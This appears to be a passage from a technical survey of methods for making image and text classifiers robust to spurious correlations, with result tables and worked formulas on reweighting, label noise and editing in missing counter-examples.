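The true labels made almost no difference on these three image datasets, but the inferred parts do not work on every dataset. On image datasets with a spurious correlation, the share of minority examples differed by an average of 28.7 percentage points between the two parts of a class. The difference was only 0.8 points in the rarer class of CivilComments and less than 2 in two of MultiNLI's three classes. Selecting the worst part in those classes would give no information about the groups, and Ghaznavi and colleagues treat both datasets as outside their method's scope.

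Inferred group labels can also capture the wrong cue. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that on the Follicles dataset, validation accuracy did not reliably predict test accuracy even with true group labels. With inferred labels, using validation accuracy to choose a model was about as good as picking one at random, possibly because the labels captured some other correlation.

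True labels carry the same risk if they cover only part of the bias. Ghaznavi and colleagues built images with two cues, a shape's style and colour, but labelled only the style. Selection with inferred parts worked better than selection with the style labels, and the advantage over last-layer retraining on style-balanced groups grew as the colour cue became stronger.

### Simpler rules and no tuning at all

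When group labels are missing, some researchers select models using only the ordinary class labels. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025), for example, selects models by accuracy on the worst class. This guards against neglect of a rare class, but it can miss bias within a class. Blond men are about 6% of the blond people in CelebA's training set, so a model could misclassify all of them and still score about 94% on the blond class.

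Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues avoid the search with a variant of JTT that adds no settings of its own. They train a network until it fits the training data and record each example's loss after every epoch. A standard clustering algorithm then groups the examples in each class into two clusters by loss history. They repeat examples from the smaller cluster until the two are the same size, then train a new network.

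Using the whole history removes the need to choose T, and equalising the clusters removes the need to choose λ. On Waterbirds, this method reached 55.9% worst-group accuracy, 11 points more than either standard training or JTT tuned by average accuracy. On CelebA it reached 40.0%, compared with 34.8% for standard training. Group DRO scored 68.5% and 85.7% in the same experiments, so the method closed little of the gap between standard training and group DRO on CelebA. The clusters contained only about 41% of the counter-examples in each dataset. These scores come from a smaller network and a reduced version of CelebA, so they are not comparable with those of Liu and colleagues.

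### Group labels in methods from 2025 and 2026

Despite these alternatives, many recent methods still use group labels for validation. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) lists JTT as "validation-group-supervised", a category between methods that need group labels in training and those that need none.

*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses no group labels to train its network but relies on a group-labelled validation set for almost every later step. It saves several versions of the network during training, fits a new last layer to each on group-balanced validation data, and keeps the version with the highest worst-group accuracy. It refits before choosing because a network with good features can score poorly with its old last layer.

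Others try to use fewer labels. Shen and colleagues use group labels for 3% of the validation data on CivilComments, 5% on Coloured MNIST and 15% on CelebA. They train a model to predict the spurious attribute on some of these labels and use the rest for tuning.

In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) use a small reference set instead of a first network's mistakes. They build this set from group-labelled validation images, with many counter-examples, and give more weight to training images whose features resemble those of reference images in the same class. They assume that the validation and test data come from the same distribution. That is reasonable for the balanced Waterbirds sets, but if a developer set aside a random part of the training data for validation, 95% of the birds in it would match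 their background.

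## When counter-examples are few, alike or mislabelled

A weight of 19 lets 50 counter-examples count for as much as 950 aligned images, but it adds no new images. Statisticians express the cost of unequal weights as an effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

With equal weights, this equals the number of examples. For the 1,000 hypothetical bird images, it is 1,900² / (950 · 1² + 50 · 19²) = 3,610,000 / 19,000 = 190.

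Suppose we estimate a fixed rule's loss from these images, and each image's loss varies independently with variance σ². The weighted average then has variance σ² / n_eff, the same as a plain average over 190 images. Its standard error is about 2.3 times that of the unweighted average over all 1,000. At a weight of 2.1, where the background rule and the shape rule tie, the effective sample size is about 950. It falls towards 50 as the weight grows.

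The same formula applies to real training sets. Giving the four Waterbirds groups equal total weight reduces the effective sample size from 4,795 images to about 650. Just Train Twice, which repeats about 257 misclassified images 100 times each, reduces it to about 355.

Variance is only part of the problem. A network can also memorise the 50 exceptions, however heavily they are weighted, and still rely on the background. Effective sample size doesn't capture this, which may explain why cutting every Waterbirds group to 56 images did so well in Idrissi and colleagues' comparison, despite leaving an effective size of only 224.

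### Repetition and variety

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, varied how often a network sees counter-examples separately from how many different ones it sees. Counter-examples made up either 1% or 5% of the images in each dataset, and either 2 (about 1%) or 128 (50%) of the 256 images in each training batch. The table gives accuracy on unbiased test sets, averaged over three runs.

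| Counter-examples in the dataset | Counter-examples in each batch | Coloured MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 49.91% | 23.98% |
| 1% | 50% | 67.19% | 33.08% |
| 5% | 1% | 77.97% | 36.66% |
| 5% | 50% | 83.77% | 46.99% |

Compared with the first row, showing the network the same counter-examples 64 times as often added 17 points on the digits and 9 on the photographs. Drawing from five times as many different counter-examples instead added 28 and 13 points. The network in the third row was shown counter-examples less often than in standard training, which would put about 13 in each batch from the 5% dataset, but it still did better than the network shown a narrow set repeatedly.

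Lee and colleagues explain that handwritten digits can be thick, narrow, tilted or scribbled. If none of the counter-examples is scribbled, the network learns only part of what identifies a digit, and repeating them more often doesn't help. The experiment changes the number of counter-examples but doesn't compare more and less varied sets of the same size, so it doesn't show whether 500 very different images would work better than 2,500 similar ones. The last row shows that repetition still helps when the set is varied.

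Upweighting is weaker still when data of every kind is scarce. Arora and Mazumder (2024), in *Hybrid Sample Synthesis-Based Debiasing of Classifier in Limited Data Setting*, used a tenth of Corrupted CIFAR-10, with about 250 counter-examples (5%). Their method beat standard training by 10.39 points and Learning from Failure by 9.08, so Learning from Failure gained only about 1.3 points over standard training. Nam and colleagues had measured a gain of almost 15 points on the full dataset with the same share of counter-examples. Learning from Failure also gained about 14 points on the full dataset with only 250 counter-examples, so their number can't fully explain the smaller gain. Having fewer aligned images probably hurts too.

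### New counter-examples from aligned images

Aligned images vary widely, so Lee and colleagues try to use that variety to diversify the counter-examples. They train one encoder to capture the cue and another to capture everything else, then swap the cue features between images in a batch. For example, the features of a waterbird photographed over water can be paired with those of a forest background. They start swapping only after some training, because features that still mix bird and background would add noise.

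Duboudin and colleagues compared this method with upweighting on three datasets in which 1% of the images had a randomly chosen cue. The cues were the colour of a digit, the colour of a small patch in the corner of a CIFAR-10 photograph, and the position of a red patch. Every test image had the same average cue, so the cue could not help predict the label.

| Method | Digit colour | Patch colour | Patch position |
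|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 65.9% | 18.1% | 27.1% |
| Just Train Twice | 94.1% | 30.5% | 40.7% |
| Learning from Failure | 94.8% | 37.7% | 40.4% |
| Feature swapping | 98.2% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Standard training on data without the cue | 99.2% | 72.7% | 72.7% |

A few hundred counter-examples were enough for upweighting to work on digits. On photographs, which vary much more, upweighting recovered at most about a third of the lost accuracy, while feature swapping recovered about 90%. However, swapping also reduced accuracy on photographs that still had the misleading patch, from about 99% to 86%.

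Separating the cue from the rest is harder in other data. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *SelecMix*, avoid the separation by blending whole images. An auxiliary model, trained to group images by whatever is easiest to learn, estimates which images share a cue. For each image xᵢ in a batch, the method picks a partner xₖ that contradicts it. The partner has either the same label and the least similar cue, or a different label and the most similar cue. The blend is

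new image = λ · xᵢ + (1 − λ) · xₖ, with the label of xₖ

where λ is a random number no larger than 1/2. Most images are aligned, so the partner is probably a counter-example. A waterbird over water might get a waterbird in a forest as its partner, and the blend would be mostly forest. The network then sees the same counter-example in many different mixtures, which should make it harder to memorise.

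The table gives test accuracy when 0.5% of the training images were counter-examples.

| Method | Coloured MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | BFFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 35.71% | 23.26% | 56.20% |
| Blending random pairs | 36.90% | 23.53% | 52.80% |
| Learning from Failure | 63.86% | 29.36% | 65.60% |
| Feature swapping | 67.37% | 30.04% | 61.60% |
| SelecMix | 70.47% | 38.14% | 71.60% |

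Blending alone had almost no effect, so the choice of pairs matters. SelecMix's lead over Learning from Failure on Corrupted CIFAR-10 was about 9 points here and 3 with 5% counter-examples, which fits the idea that it makes up for a shortage of counter-examples. Knowing the cue better would not have helped much. With 1% counter-examples, combining SelecMix with Learning from Failure gave 43.68% on Corrupted CIFAR-10, and using the true cue labels to choose the pairs gave 43.35%.

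The main assumption behind Hwang and colleagues' method is that networks learn the cue first. They say it is unclear how to check this beforehand, and that if it is false, the method could increase reliance on the cue. Two of their three datasets have the easy cue built in.

### Training on a tenth of the data

Another way to address the problem of repetition is to train without repeating any examples. The method in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* selects a small part of the training set and trains a standard network on it, weighting the classes equally.

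The method scores each example twice. The first score is the example's average loss over the training of a network that over-relies on the cue, so a high value suggests a counter-example. The second score comes from another network, which is trained with the first network's predictions added to its own and so has to learn what the first one missed. This score estimates how hard the bird is to recognise, whatever the background. The method selects examples with a high first score until there are none left or the selection is full. It fills any remaining places with aligned examples. When the selection is small, it usually takes these from the whole range of the second score to keep some variety.

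Using 10% of the Waterbirds images, the method reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.9%. The same kind of training gave 81.2% on all the images and 62.2% on a random 10%. Using the true group labels to keep every counter-example, and choosing the rest at random, gave 92.7%. On coloured digits with 0.5% counter-examples, the method reached 83.4%, compared with 56.6% for training on all the images.

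On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% when a fifth of the images were kept to 88.6% with two fifths and 83.5% with three fifths. The dataset has 240 counter-examples, which could make up half of a selection of 479 images but only 8% of one of 2,877. The best selection size therefore depends on the number of counter-examples, which someone without group labels doesn't know.

Mislabelled images would also tend to get a high first score. If a tenth of the Waterbirds labels were wrong, there would be about 480 mislabelled images and 240 counter-examples for 479 places. The published tests don't include added label noise.

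### Why label errors look like counter-examples

If a biased network gives "landbird" a probability of 98% for any bird on land, its loss is 3.9 both for a real waterbird in a forest and for a forest landbird mislabelled as "waterbird". Methods that identify counter-examples by loss or misclassification therefore can't distinguish the two.

Label errors can easily outnumber counter-examples, because they come mostly from the large groups. Flipping a random tenth of the Waterbirds labels would mislabel about 350 landbirds on land as waterbirds. About 50 of the 56 real waterbirds on land would keep their label, so seven in eight images in that group would be mislabelled.

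Ahn and Yun (2022), in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, found that Learning from Failure, Just Train Twice and feature swapping all assign overlapping scores to mislabelled aligned images and correctly labelled counter-examples. All three methods compare a prediction with the given label, so a wrong label distorts the score.

### One per cent of random labels

Duboudin and colleagues tested the effect of label errors using images of coloured digits. Each digit had the colour of its true class, and 1% of the images got a label chosen at random from all ten classes. The test set came from the same distribution, including the random labels. Since a random label is right one time in ten, about 0.9% of labels were wrong, and no model could be expected to score much above 99.1%.

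| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 99.3% |
| Standard training | 99.2% |
| Feature swapping | 99.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 63.9% |

Learning from Failure did best at the very start of training, before it had put much extra weight on the difficult images. Its performance then collapsed within a few iterations and did not recover.

The weight formula suggests why. Once the biased network has learned colour, almost all the weight goes to the mislabelled images, and the second network learns from them to avoid the label that fits the colour. The correctly labelled images could correct this mistake, but as the second network gets worse on them, the formula lowers their weight further.

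Just Train Twice has no such feedback, because it fixes the weights before the second run and every image keeps a weight of at least 1. The ten classes also protect it. Suppose a share ε of the labels is wrong, spread evenly over the K − 1 wrong classes, and the error set contains exactly these images. For digits of one class, a particular wrong label outweighs the right one only if

λ · ε / (K − 1) > 1 − ε

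With ten classes and 0.9% of the labels wrong (K = 10, ε = 0.009), the repetition factor λ would have to exceed about 990. With two classes and 10% of the labels wrong, it would only have to exceed 9. Liu and colleagues used λ = 100 on Waterbirds.

Jo and colleagues report that the worst-group accuracy of Just Train Twice on Waterbirds falls from 84.6% with the original labels to 56.5% when 10% of the training labels are randomly flipped, and to 6.0% when 20% are flipped. Its success on the coloured digits therefore does not show that it is robust to label errors in general.

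In the 2023 test, colour is a reliable guide at test time and the only images that contradict it are mislabelled, so upweighting them cannot help Learning from Failure. Duboudin and colleagues give a single figure for each method, with no spread between runs. The test shows that about 1% of wrong labels can ruin a loss-based method, but not how often this would happen in a dataset that also has real counter-examples.

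### Debiasing before denoising

Ahn and Yun studied datasets that are both biased and mislabelled. Many denoising methods, which handle noisy labels, discard or downweight examples with a high loss, whereas debiasing methods give those examples more weight. On coloured digits with nearly 5,000 wrong labels, the denoising methods they tried removed almost all the mislabelled images but also many of the counter-examples. When Ahn and Yun used the true cue labels to give counter-examples 50 times the weight, the network learned them, their loss fell, and denoising kept far more of them. They conclude that debiasing should come before denoising and should not use the given labels.

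Their method, DENEB, does this in three steps.

1. Train a biased network, restricting it after a short warm-up to examples with a low loss, which are mostly aligned and correctly labelled.
2. Compute the entropy of its prediction for each example, H = −Σ p_c · log p_c over the classes c, and sample examples in proportion to H.
3. Train the final network on these samples with a denoising method.

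Entropy measures how unsure the network is and doesn't depend on the given label. If the network assigns a 99% probability to "landbird" for a landbird on land, the entropy H is 0.06, even if the image is mislabelled. If it is split 60% to 40% on a waterbird on land, H is 0.67 and training draws that image 12 times as often. This weighting depends on the biased network being unsure about counter-examples. A network that used only the background would be confidently wrong about them, and their entropy would be low.

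The table gives accuracy on unbiased test sets after Ahn and Yun replaced 10% of the training labels with random ones. Counter-examples made up 1% of the first two datasets. The denoising method in the fourth row is generalised cross-entropy, the loss that Learning from Failure uses to keep its first network biased and that DENEB uses in its last step.

| Method | Coloured MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | BAR | BFFHQ |
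|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 39.24% | 25.43% | 54.37% | 71.38% |
| Learning from Failure | 29.87% | 24.51% | 53.62% | 54.35% |
| Just Train Twice | 63.24% | 23.75% | 55.67% | 70.18% |
| Denoising only | 19.52% | 24.96% | 56.39% | 68.45% |
| DENEB | 91.81% | 26.05% | 62.30% | 75.24% |

Learning from Failure did worse than standard training on all four datasets. DENEB made a large gain only on the digits. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, its advantage over standard training is about the size of the variation between runs. Cleaner weights therefore did little for photographs with so few counter-examples.

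Hwang and colleagues also tested SelecMix with wrong labels, and it still outperformed Learning from Failure and feature swapping. They suggest that blending itself gives some protection. Their rule for choosing partners can still pick a mislabelled image, since a landbird on land labelled "waterbird" looks like an ideal partner for a waterbird over water.

### Weights from a trusted reference set

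Jo and colleagues' method, POTER, weights training images by their resemblance to trusted validation images rather than by their loss. It uses optimal transport, which finds the way to move one collection of points onto another with the smallest total distance. POTER uses the squared distance between image features, and it only matches training and validation images that share a label. The solution gives each training image a number fᵢ, which measures how much the total would rise if that image had more weight. The image's weight is proportional to exp(−fᵢ / τ), where τ controls how unequal the weights are.

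A landbird on land that is mislabelled "waterbird" has to be matched to reference waterbirds, many of them on land. The background fits but the bird doesn't, so the image is far from its matches and gets little weight. Using only each image's distance to its nearest reference images gave 76.7% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 90.9% for POTER. Thousands of similar images can all be close to the same few reference images, but optimal transport limits how much weight can be matched to each one.

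Jo and colleagues also cap the largest weights so that a few images don't dominate. The average weights they report for the four Waterbirds groups imply an effective sample size of at most about 1,340, roughly twice the size under equal group weights.

The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as the share of flipped training labels rises. KNN-RAD corrects labels by comparing each image with its neighbours, then retrains the last layer. END selects examples by the uncertainty of a first network's predictions, much as DENEB does.

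| Method | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |

Wrong labels lower Group DRO's score steeply, even though it is given the background of every training image, because they raise the loss of the group it is meant to help. END's score hardly changes, but it starts 8 points lower. Errors confined to the counter-examples are harder for KNN-RAD to handle, because a mislabelled image then has mislabelled neighbours. When 60% of the labels in the two small Waterbirds groups were flipped, KNN-RAD scored 7.5% and POTER scored 78.3%.

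POTER's advantage disappears on CivilComments, where the main imbalance is between toxic and non-toxic comments. With 30% of labels flipped, POTER scored 63.1%, while a method that upweights high-loss examples scored 63.3%. Tuning had made that method's example weights nearly equal, so it no longer emphasised the mislabelled comments.

The reference set can be small and have some wrong labels. About 60 images were enough for 89.8% accuracy on Waterbirds, and flipping 30% of the reference labels lowered accuracy only to 82.5%. But the set has to contain counter-examples, and Jo and colleagues leave open what to do when a whole group is missing from it.

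## Training sets with no counter-examples

Suppose we delete the 50 counter-examples from the hypothetical bird images. In the 950 that remain, the background always matches the bird, so the background rule makes no mistakes. The noisy shape rule still gets 95 images wrong. The background rule's weighted error is zero under any weights, so reweighting can't give the shape rule a lower error.

The usual formula for balancing the two kinds of image breaks down too. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias*, write it as

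loss = n_c / (γ · n_a) · (sum of losses over aligned images) + (sum of losses over counter-examples)

where n_c and n_a are the numbers of counter-examples and aligned images, and γ adjusts the balance. If n_c is 0, the factor in front is zero and the second sum is empty, so every model has a loss of zero.

Zhao and colleagues' own method, gradient alignment, adjusts the weights during training so that both kinds of image keep contributing about equally to the parameter updates. They say it doesn't apply to fully biased data either, although it needs surprisingly few counter-examples. The table gives accuracy on an unbiased test set of coloured digits.

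| Counter-examples in training | Standard training | Plain reweighting | Gradient alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 32.8% | 56.0% | 68.0% |
| 60 | 18.3% | 27.3% | 60.0% |
| 30 | 14.1% | 22.9% | 53.9% |

Thirty images are about three per digit. When those are gone too, the information has to come from somewhere else.

### Three datasets where every image has the cue

Duboudin and colleagues compared upweighting with feature swapping on datasets with 1% counter-examples. These datasets are variants of three that have no counter-examples. In the first, every handwritten digit has the colour of its class. In the second, every CIFAR-10 photograph has a 5-by-5-pixel patch of its class's colour in the top left corner. In the third, the patch is always red and its position gives the class, such as top left for planes and bottom right for horses.

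The test images again carry the average cue. The validation set contains the same images, but each carries the cue that matches its class. The table gives test accuracy for a ResNet-18 without pretraining, averaged over three runs. Random guessing would score 10%.

| Method | Digit colour | Patch colour | Patch position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 18.8% | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| Learning from Failure | 9.8% | 10.2% | 10.6% |
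| Just Train Twice | 12.5% | 10.4% | 10.0% |
| Feature swapping | 14.8% | 10.0% | 10.2% |
| Spectral decoupling | 24.5% | 10.4% | 10.2% |
| Duboudin and colleagues' method | 97.3% | 78.9% | 75.6% |
| Standard training on data without the cue | 99.4% | 77.4% | 77.4% |

Just Train Twice depends on the first network's mistakes, but here that network stopped making any before the end of its first epoch. Duboudin and colleagues therefore stopped training it earlier, after it reached 99% accuracy on ten batches. The images it still got wrong had the same cue as all the others, so repeating them didn't help. In Learning from Failure, both networks can learn the colour, and the weights are then based only on a comparison of two losses close to zero. Feature swapping could in principle produce digits in new colours, but it probably needs some counter-examples to learn which features are the cue.

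Spectral decoupling doesn't use counter-examples. It penalises large outputs from the network, so that training doesn't stop at the most predictive pattern. Zhao and colleagues recommend methods of this type for fully biased data, but here it helped little on the digits and not at all on the photographs. It worked better with a much smaller network, where it reached 49.1%, 30.5% and 29.1%.

### Erasing the cue from the training images

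Duboudin and colleagues try to remove the colour from a red 3 and leave the rest of the image unchanged, so that a classifier has to learn the shape. Their method has four parts, which normally train at the same time.

1. A first classifier trains in the standard way and learns the cue.
2. An encoder turns each image into a code, and a decoder rebuilds the image from that code and the first classifier's features.
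3. The decoder also produces an altered version of each image, which is meant to leave a final classifier as uncertain as possible.
4. The final classifier trains on the original and altered images, using the original labels for both.

The second part uses hybrid images to separate the cue from everything else. Given the code of a red 3 and the first classifier's features of a blue 7, the decoder should produce a blue 3. One penalty applies if the first classifier labels this hybrid differently from the blue 7, and another if the encoder gives it a different code from the red 3. Because the code has to stay the same when the colour changes, training discourages the encoder from storing colour in the code.

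For the altered images, the decoder minimises

loss = −(1/K) · Σ log p_c

where K is the number of classes and p_c is the final classifier's probability for class c. With ten classes, the loss is lowest, at 2.30, when every class gets 10%. If one class gets 91% and the others get 1% each, it is 4.15. An image that gives no hint of its class should no longer contain the cue.

A blank image would also satisfy this objective, so Duboudin and colleagues add two constraints. The altered image must keep the same code as the original, and it must stay close to the hybrids made by combining that code with randomly chosen partners. Since the partners keep changing, the image that stays closest to the hybrids overall is a 3 in an average colour.

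The decoder has to confuse the final classifier, not the first one. According to Duboudin and colleagues, confusing the first classifier only changes the cue without completely removing it. The final classifier keeps learning from the altered images, so the decoder has to remove any trace of colour that still predicts the class.

This contest can go too far and erase the digit as well. They set the weight of the uncertainty term by watching the decoder's loss during training. The loss should rise slowly, as the final classifier learns to recognise the altered images. If it falls, the decoder is destroying information faster than the classifier can learn from it. This check requires no counter-examples or test images, and the same settings worked for all three datasets.

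### The remaining reliance on the cue

The accuracies of 97.3% on digits and 78.9% and 75.6% on photographs are close to what the same network achieves without any cue in the data, but they don't show that the final classifier ignores the cue. With the matching patch added, it scored 93.8% on the patch-colour pictures and 98.0% on the patch-position ones, about 15 and 22 points more than with the average patch.

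Duboudin and colleagues intend this. They expect what a network learns first on real data to be a mixture of good and spurious features, so they keep the original images in the training set. But an average patch can't indicate the wrong class. A photograph of a horse with the patch for planes would be a harder test, and they don't report one.

Instead of counter-examples, the method relies on three assumptions about images. The cue must be what a network learns first, it must be separable from the rest of the picture, and the rest must contain enough evidence for the class. The method uses no extra data, and because it doesn't search for exceptions, having 1% random labels in the data hardly affected it (99.0% accuracy). Adding real counter-examples doesn't help it. With 1% of them in the data, a small version of the method scored 97.6%, 68.9% and 64.7%, slightly less than without any.

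### Ablation and real photographs

Duboudin and colleagues used the small version to test whether the method needs all its parts. Without the separation step, the decoder was trained only to produce images that made the classifier uncertain and stayed close to the original. They tried five weights for the uncertainty term, and the table gives the best result for each dataset.

| Version | Digit colour | Patch colour | Patch position |
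|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 98.4% | 69.2% | 67.3% |
| No separation of the cue, best weight | 67.1% | 69.3% | 60.3% |
| No uncertainty term | 97.7% | 16.0% | 17.3% |

Separation matters most for the digits, probably because colour covers the whole shape. On patch colour, the simpler version did as well as the full method. However, each dataset needed a different weight, and choosing those weights required a test set.

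The uncertainty term matters most for the patches. Without it, the decoder replaced the red patch with a brown one in the same place, which still revealed the class. The separation was imperfect for patch colour, and some of the original colour remained.

Their only test on real photographs used BAR, the dataset of six actions in their typical places. Their method scored 54.4%, Learning from Failure 54.3%, feature swapping 53.6% and standard training 49.1%. The results varied by one to three points between runs, so the three debiasing methods are effectively tied. Because BAR contains some counter-examples, the tie shows that a method can match upweighting without looking for them, but not that it can correct the bias when a set of photographs has none.

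One difficulty is that the method removes what identifies a class, which in a photograph may be only part of the background. The altered BAR images seem to show this, as they had lost most of their bright colours but not blue, which is common in diving, pole vaulting and fishing.

### Classifiers trained to disagree

If the background and the bird both predict every training label, the labels can't show which one the model should use. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduces DivDis, a method that learns both rules and asks a person to choose between them. DivDis needs a second set of images from the setting where people will use the model. These images need no labels, but some must show a bird against a background that doesn't match its class.

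DivDis trains one network with two final layers, or heads. Both heads learn to classify the labelled images. On the unlabelled images, training also minimises the mutual information between their predictions:

I = Σ over a and b of p(a, b) · log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is the share of images on which one head predicts a and the other predicts b. Suppose the unlabelled set has 1,000 birds, with 250 of each kind on each background. If both heads use the background, they always agree, and I is log 2, or 0.69. If one uses the background and the other the bird, they agree on half the images, and I is 0.

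Rewarding disagreement alone wouldn't be enough, because one head could reverse all of the other's predictions and still use the same feature. Mutual information is 0.69 in that case too. An optional extra term keeps each head's predictions close to an expected mix of classes, so that a head can't satisfy the objective by always predicting "landbird".

To choose between the heads, a person labels a few images, usually 16, on which the heads differ most, and keeps the head with more correct answers. In a test with a digit next to a photograph of a car or truck, one label was enough. A person can also choose without new labels by looking at heat maps of a training image. In this test, both heads gave the same answer for the image, but the heat maps showed that one relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle.

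The training sets come from three familiar benchmarks, with all counter-examples removed, and the unlabelled set consists of the original validation images. In this CelebA task, the label is whether the mouth is slightly open and the cue is lipstick. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| Standard training | 7.0% | 57.0% | 22.8% |
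| Just Train Twice | 26.5% | 51.2% | 40.5% |
| Group DRO | 47.1% | 59.3% | 39.8% |
| DivDis | 82.4% | 85.6% | 71.5% |

Lee and colleagues expected the upweighting methods to fail here, and the other methods also didn't get the unlabelled images that DivDis used. A fairer comparison gives rival methods some labelled images from the target setting. DivDis did better with four such labels than either standard training or last-layer retraining did with 128. Training two ordinary networks and choosing the better one reached only 36.0% on Waterbirds, so most of the gain comes from making the heads differ.

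More cues make the problem harder. In one test, each image combined four small pictures from different datasets, and all four predicted the label. With four heads, the best accuracy on the hardest picture was 53.4%, barely above chance, although a network trained directly on it could reach 68.7%.

### What the unlabelled images must contain

The unlabelled images provide information that the training set lacks, because they include waterbirds on land. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested how much the result depends on the composition of the unlabelled images by varying the share in which the cue matched the class. They always picked the better classifier head, so that a poor choice between heads couldn't affect the results.

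DivDis worked best when the cue matched in half of the images. D-BAT, a related method that trains its classifiers one after another and rewards direct disagreement, worked best when the cue never matched. Away from these points, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. As the share of images with a matching cue approached 100%, the accuracy of both methods fell to chance.

If the background matches the bird in 75% of the unlabelled images, a perfect bird classifier and a perfect background classifier agree on 75% of them, and their mutual information is about 0.13. DivDis, which minimizes mutual information, then selects some other pair of rules that is closer to independent. The balanced Waterbirds validation set is therefore the best case for DivDis, while a random part of a fully biased training set would be useless as its unlabelled data.

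Benoit and colleagues also found that results depended on the network's architecture and pretraining. Using the second-best combination instead of the best lowered performance by up to 20 points. For the same training data, they could construct unlabelled sets on which one architecture learned the right rule and another did no better than guessing, and others that reversed the outcome. Training more than two classifiers did not meaningfully improve results in their experiments.

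### Editing in the missing counter-examples

*BiasEdit* creates the missing counter-examples with general-purpose AI models. A vision-language model lists keywords for every training image. For each class, the method considers the keywords that make the class more likely and picks the one with the highest mutual information with the class label. On fully biased versions of the benchmarks, it picked "forest" for landbirds, "water" for waterbirds, "woman" for young faces and "man" for old faces.

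Both conditions are necessary. Without the mutual-information condition, the method picked rare words, such as "brazil" for old faces. With mutual information alone, it picked "water" for both kinds of bird. An older tool, which looks for words common among misclassified images, returned "glasses" and "long day" for young faces. This is probably because a model trained on fully biased data makes few informative mistakes.

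An image-editing model then makes two new versions of every training image, one that changes only the cue and one that changes only the class. When the class is age and the cue is gender, for example, the model turns a photo of a young woman into one of a young man and one of an old woman. A standard network trains on the originals and the edits together.

The table gives accuracy on counter-examples before the slash and on aligned images after it. The training sets had no counter-examples, and the researchers chose the checkpoint using equally biased validation data.

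| Method | Coloured MNIST | BFFHQ | Dogs & Cats | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.6% / 100.0% | 38.0% / 99.3% | 20.0% / 97.3% | 21.7% / 95.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 1.1% / 100.0% | 39.5% / 97.9% | 30.4% / 83.5% | 39.9% / 83.5% |
| SelecMix | 2.2% / 99.9% | 39.2% / 92.2% | 32.4% / 72.3% | 54.7% / 84.2% |
| BiasEdit | 91.3% / 96.6% | 62.5% / 98.9% | 59.0% / 96.9% | 58.3% / 91.5% |

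Accuracy on the digits improved dramatically, and the test was harder than Duboudin and colleagues', because these digits had another class's colour rather than an average colour. Accuracy on the photographs improved much less. All three photographic tasks have two classes, so 58% to 62% on counter-examples is only a little better than guessing. Accuracy on aligned images stayed above 90%, so the networks still relied heavily on the cue.

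Sampling the enlarged set down to its original size lowered the average of the two accuracies on Waterbirds only from 74.9% to 74.1%, so the gain doesn't come from having three times as many images. Editing also worked better than generating new pictures from text descriptions, which gave 62.0% on Waterbirds and lowered the average on BFFHQ from 68.6% to 62.0%. Generated pictures often changed the pose or camera angle as well, while edits kept most of the original.

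BiasEdit replaces the missing counter-examples with knowledge from other datasets. Its pretrained models were trained on enough examples of birds and forests to distinguish the two and to generate a waterbird among trees. The method also needs the class names so that it can discard them before it picks the cue, because in a fully biased dataset "waterbird" predicts the label at least as well as "water" does. A word such as "duck" could also pass both statistical tests, although on Waterbirds the three top-ranked words for each class all described the background.

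The quality of this knowledge depends on the models that supply it. On BFFHQ, results improved when the researchers replaced an older vision-language model and editor with newer ones. They also tried the method on web photographs of doctors and nurses, where it identified gender as the cue. Accuracy on counter-examples rose from 44.0% to 53.1%, but accuracy on aligned images fell from 92.4% to 88.3%.

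## Training sets with little or no bias

Debiasing methods that work without group labels assume that the training set contains a strong cue. This is safe on the usual benchmarks, because researchers built or chose those datasets for their bias. On other data, these methods may do damage if there is no bias to correct.

### Magnitude and prevalence

Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, measure bias separately for each value of an attribute, such as "water" for the background. The magnitude of a value a compares the labels of all examples with the labels of those that carry a:

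magnitude(a) = Σ over labels y of P(y) · log [ P(y) / P(y | a) ]

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It is zero when the value doesn't shift the labels at all. Prevalence is the share of examples that carry any value with a magnitude above a threshold θ:

prevalence = Σ of P(a) over all values a with magnitude(a) > θ

The remaining examples are bias-neutral. The table shows a hypothetical set of 1,000 photographs, half of them of waterbirds.

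| Background | Waterbirds | Landbirds | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | 90 | 10 | 0.51 |
| Garden | 135 | 165 | 0.005 |
| Sky | 275 | 325 | 0.003 |

For the lake, the sum is 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1), or 0.51. At a threshold of 0.1, only the lake counts as biased, so the prevalence is 100/1,000, or 0.1. The set has 90 aligned images, 10 counter-examples and 900 neutral images. In the earlier set of 950 aligned images and 50 counter-examples, assuming equal numbers of each bird on matching backgrounds, both backgrounds have a magnitude of 0.83, so the prevalence is 1 and no image is neutral.

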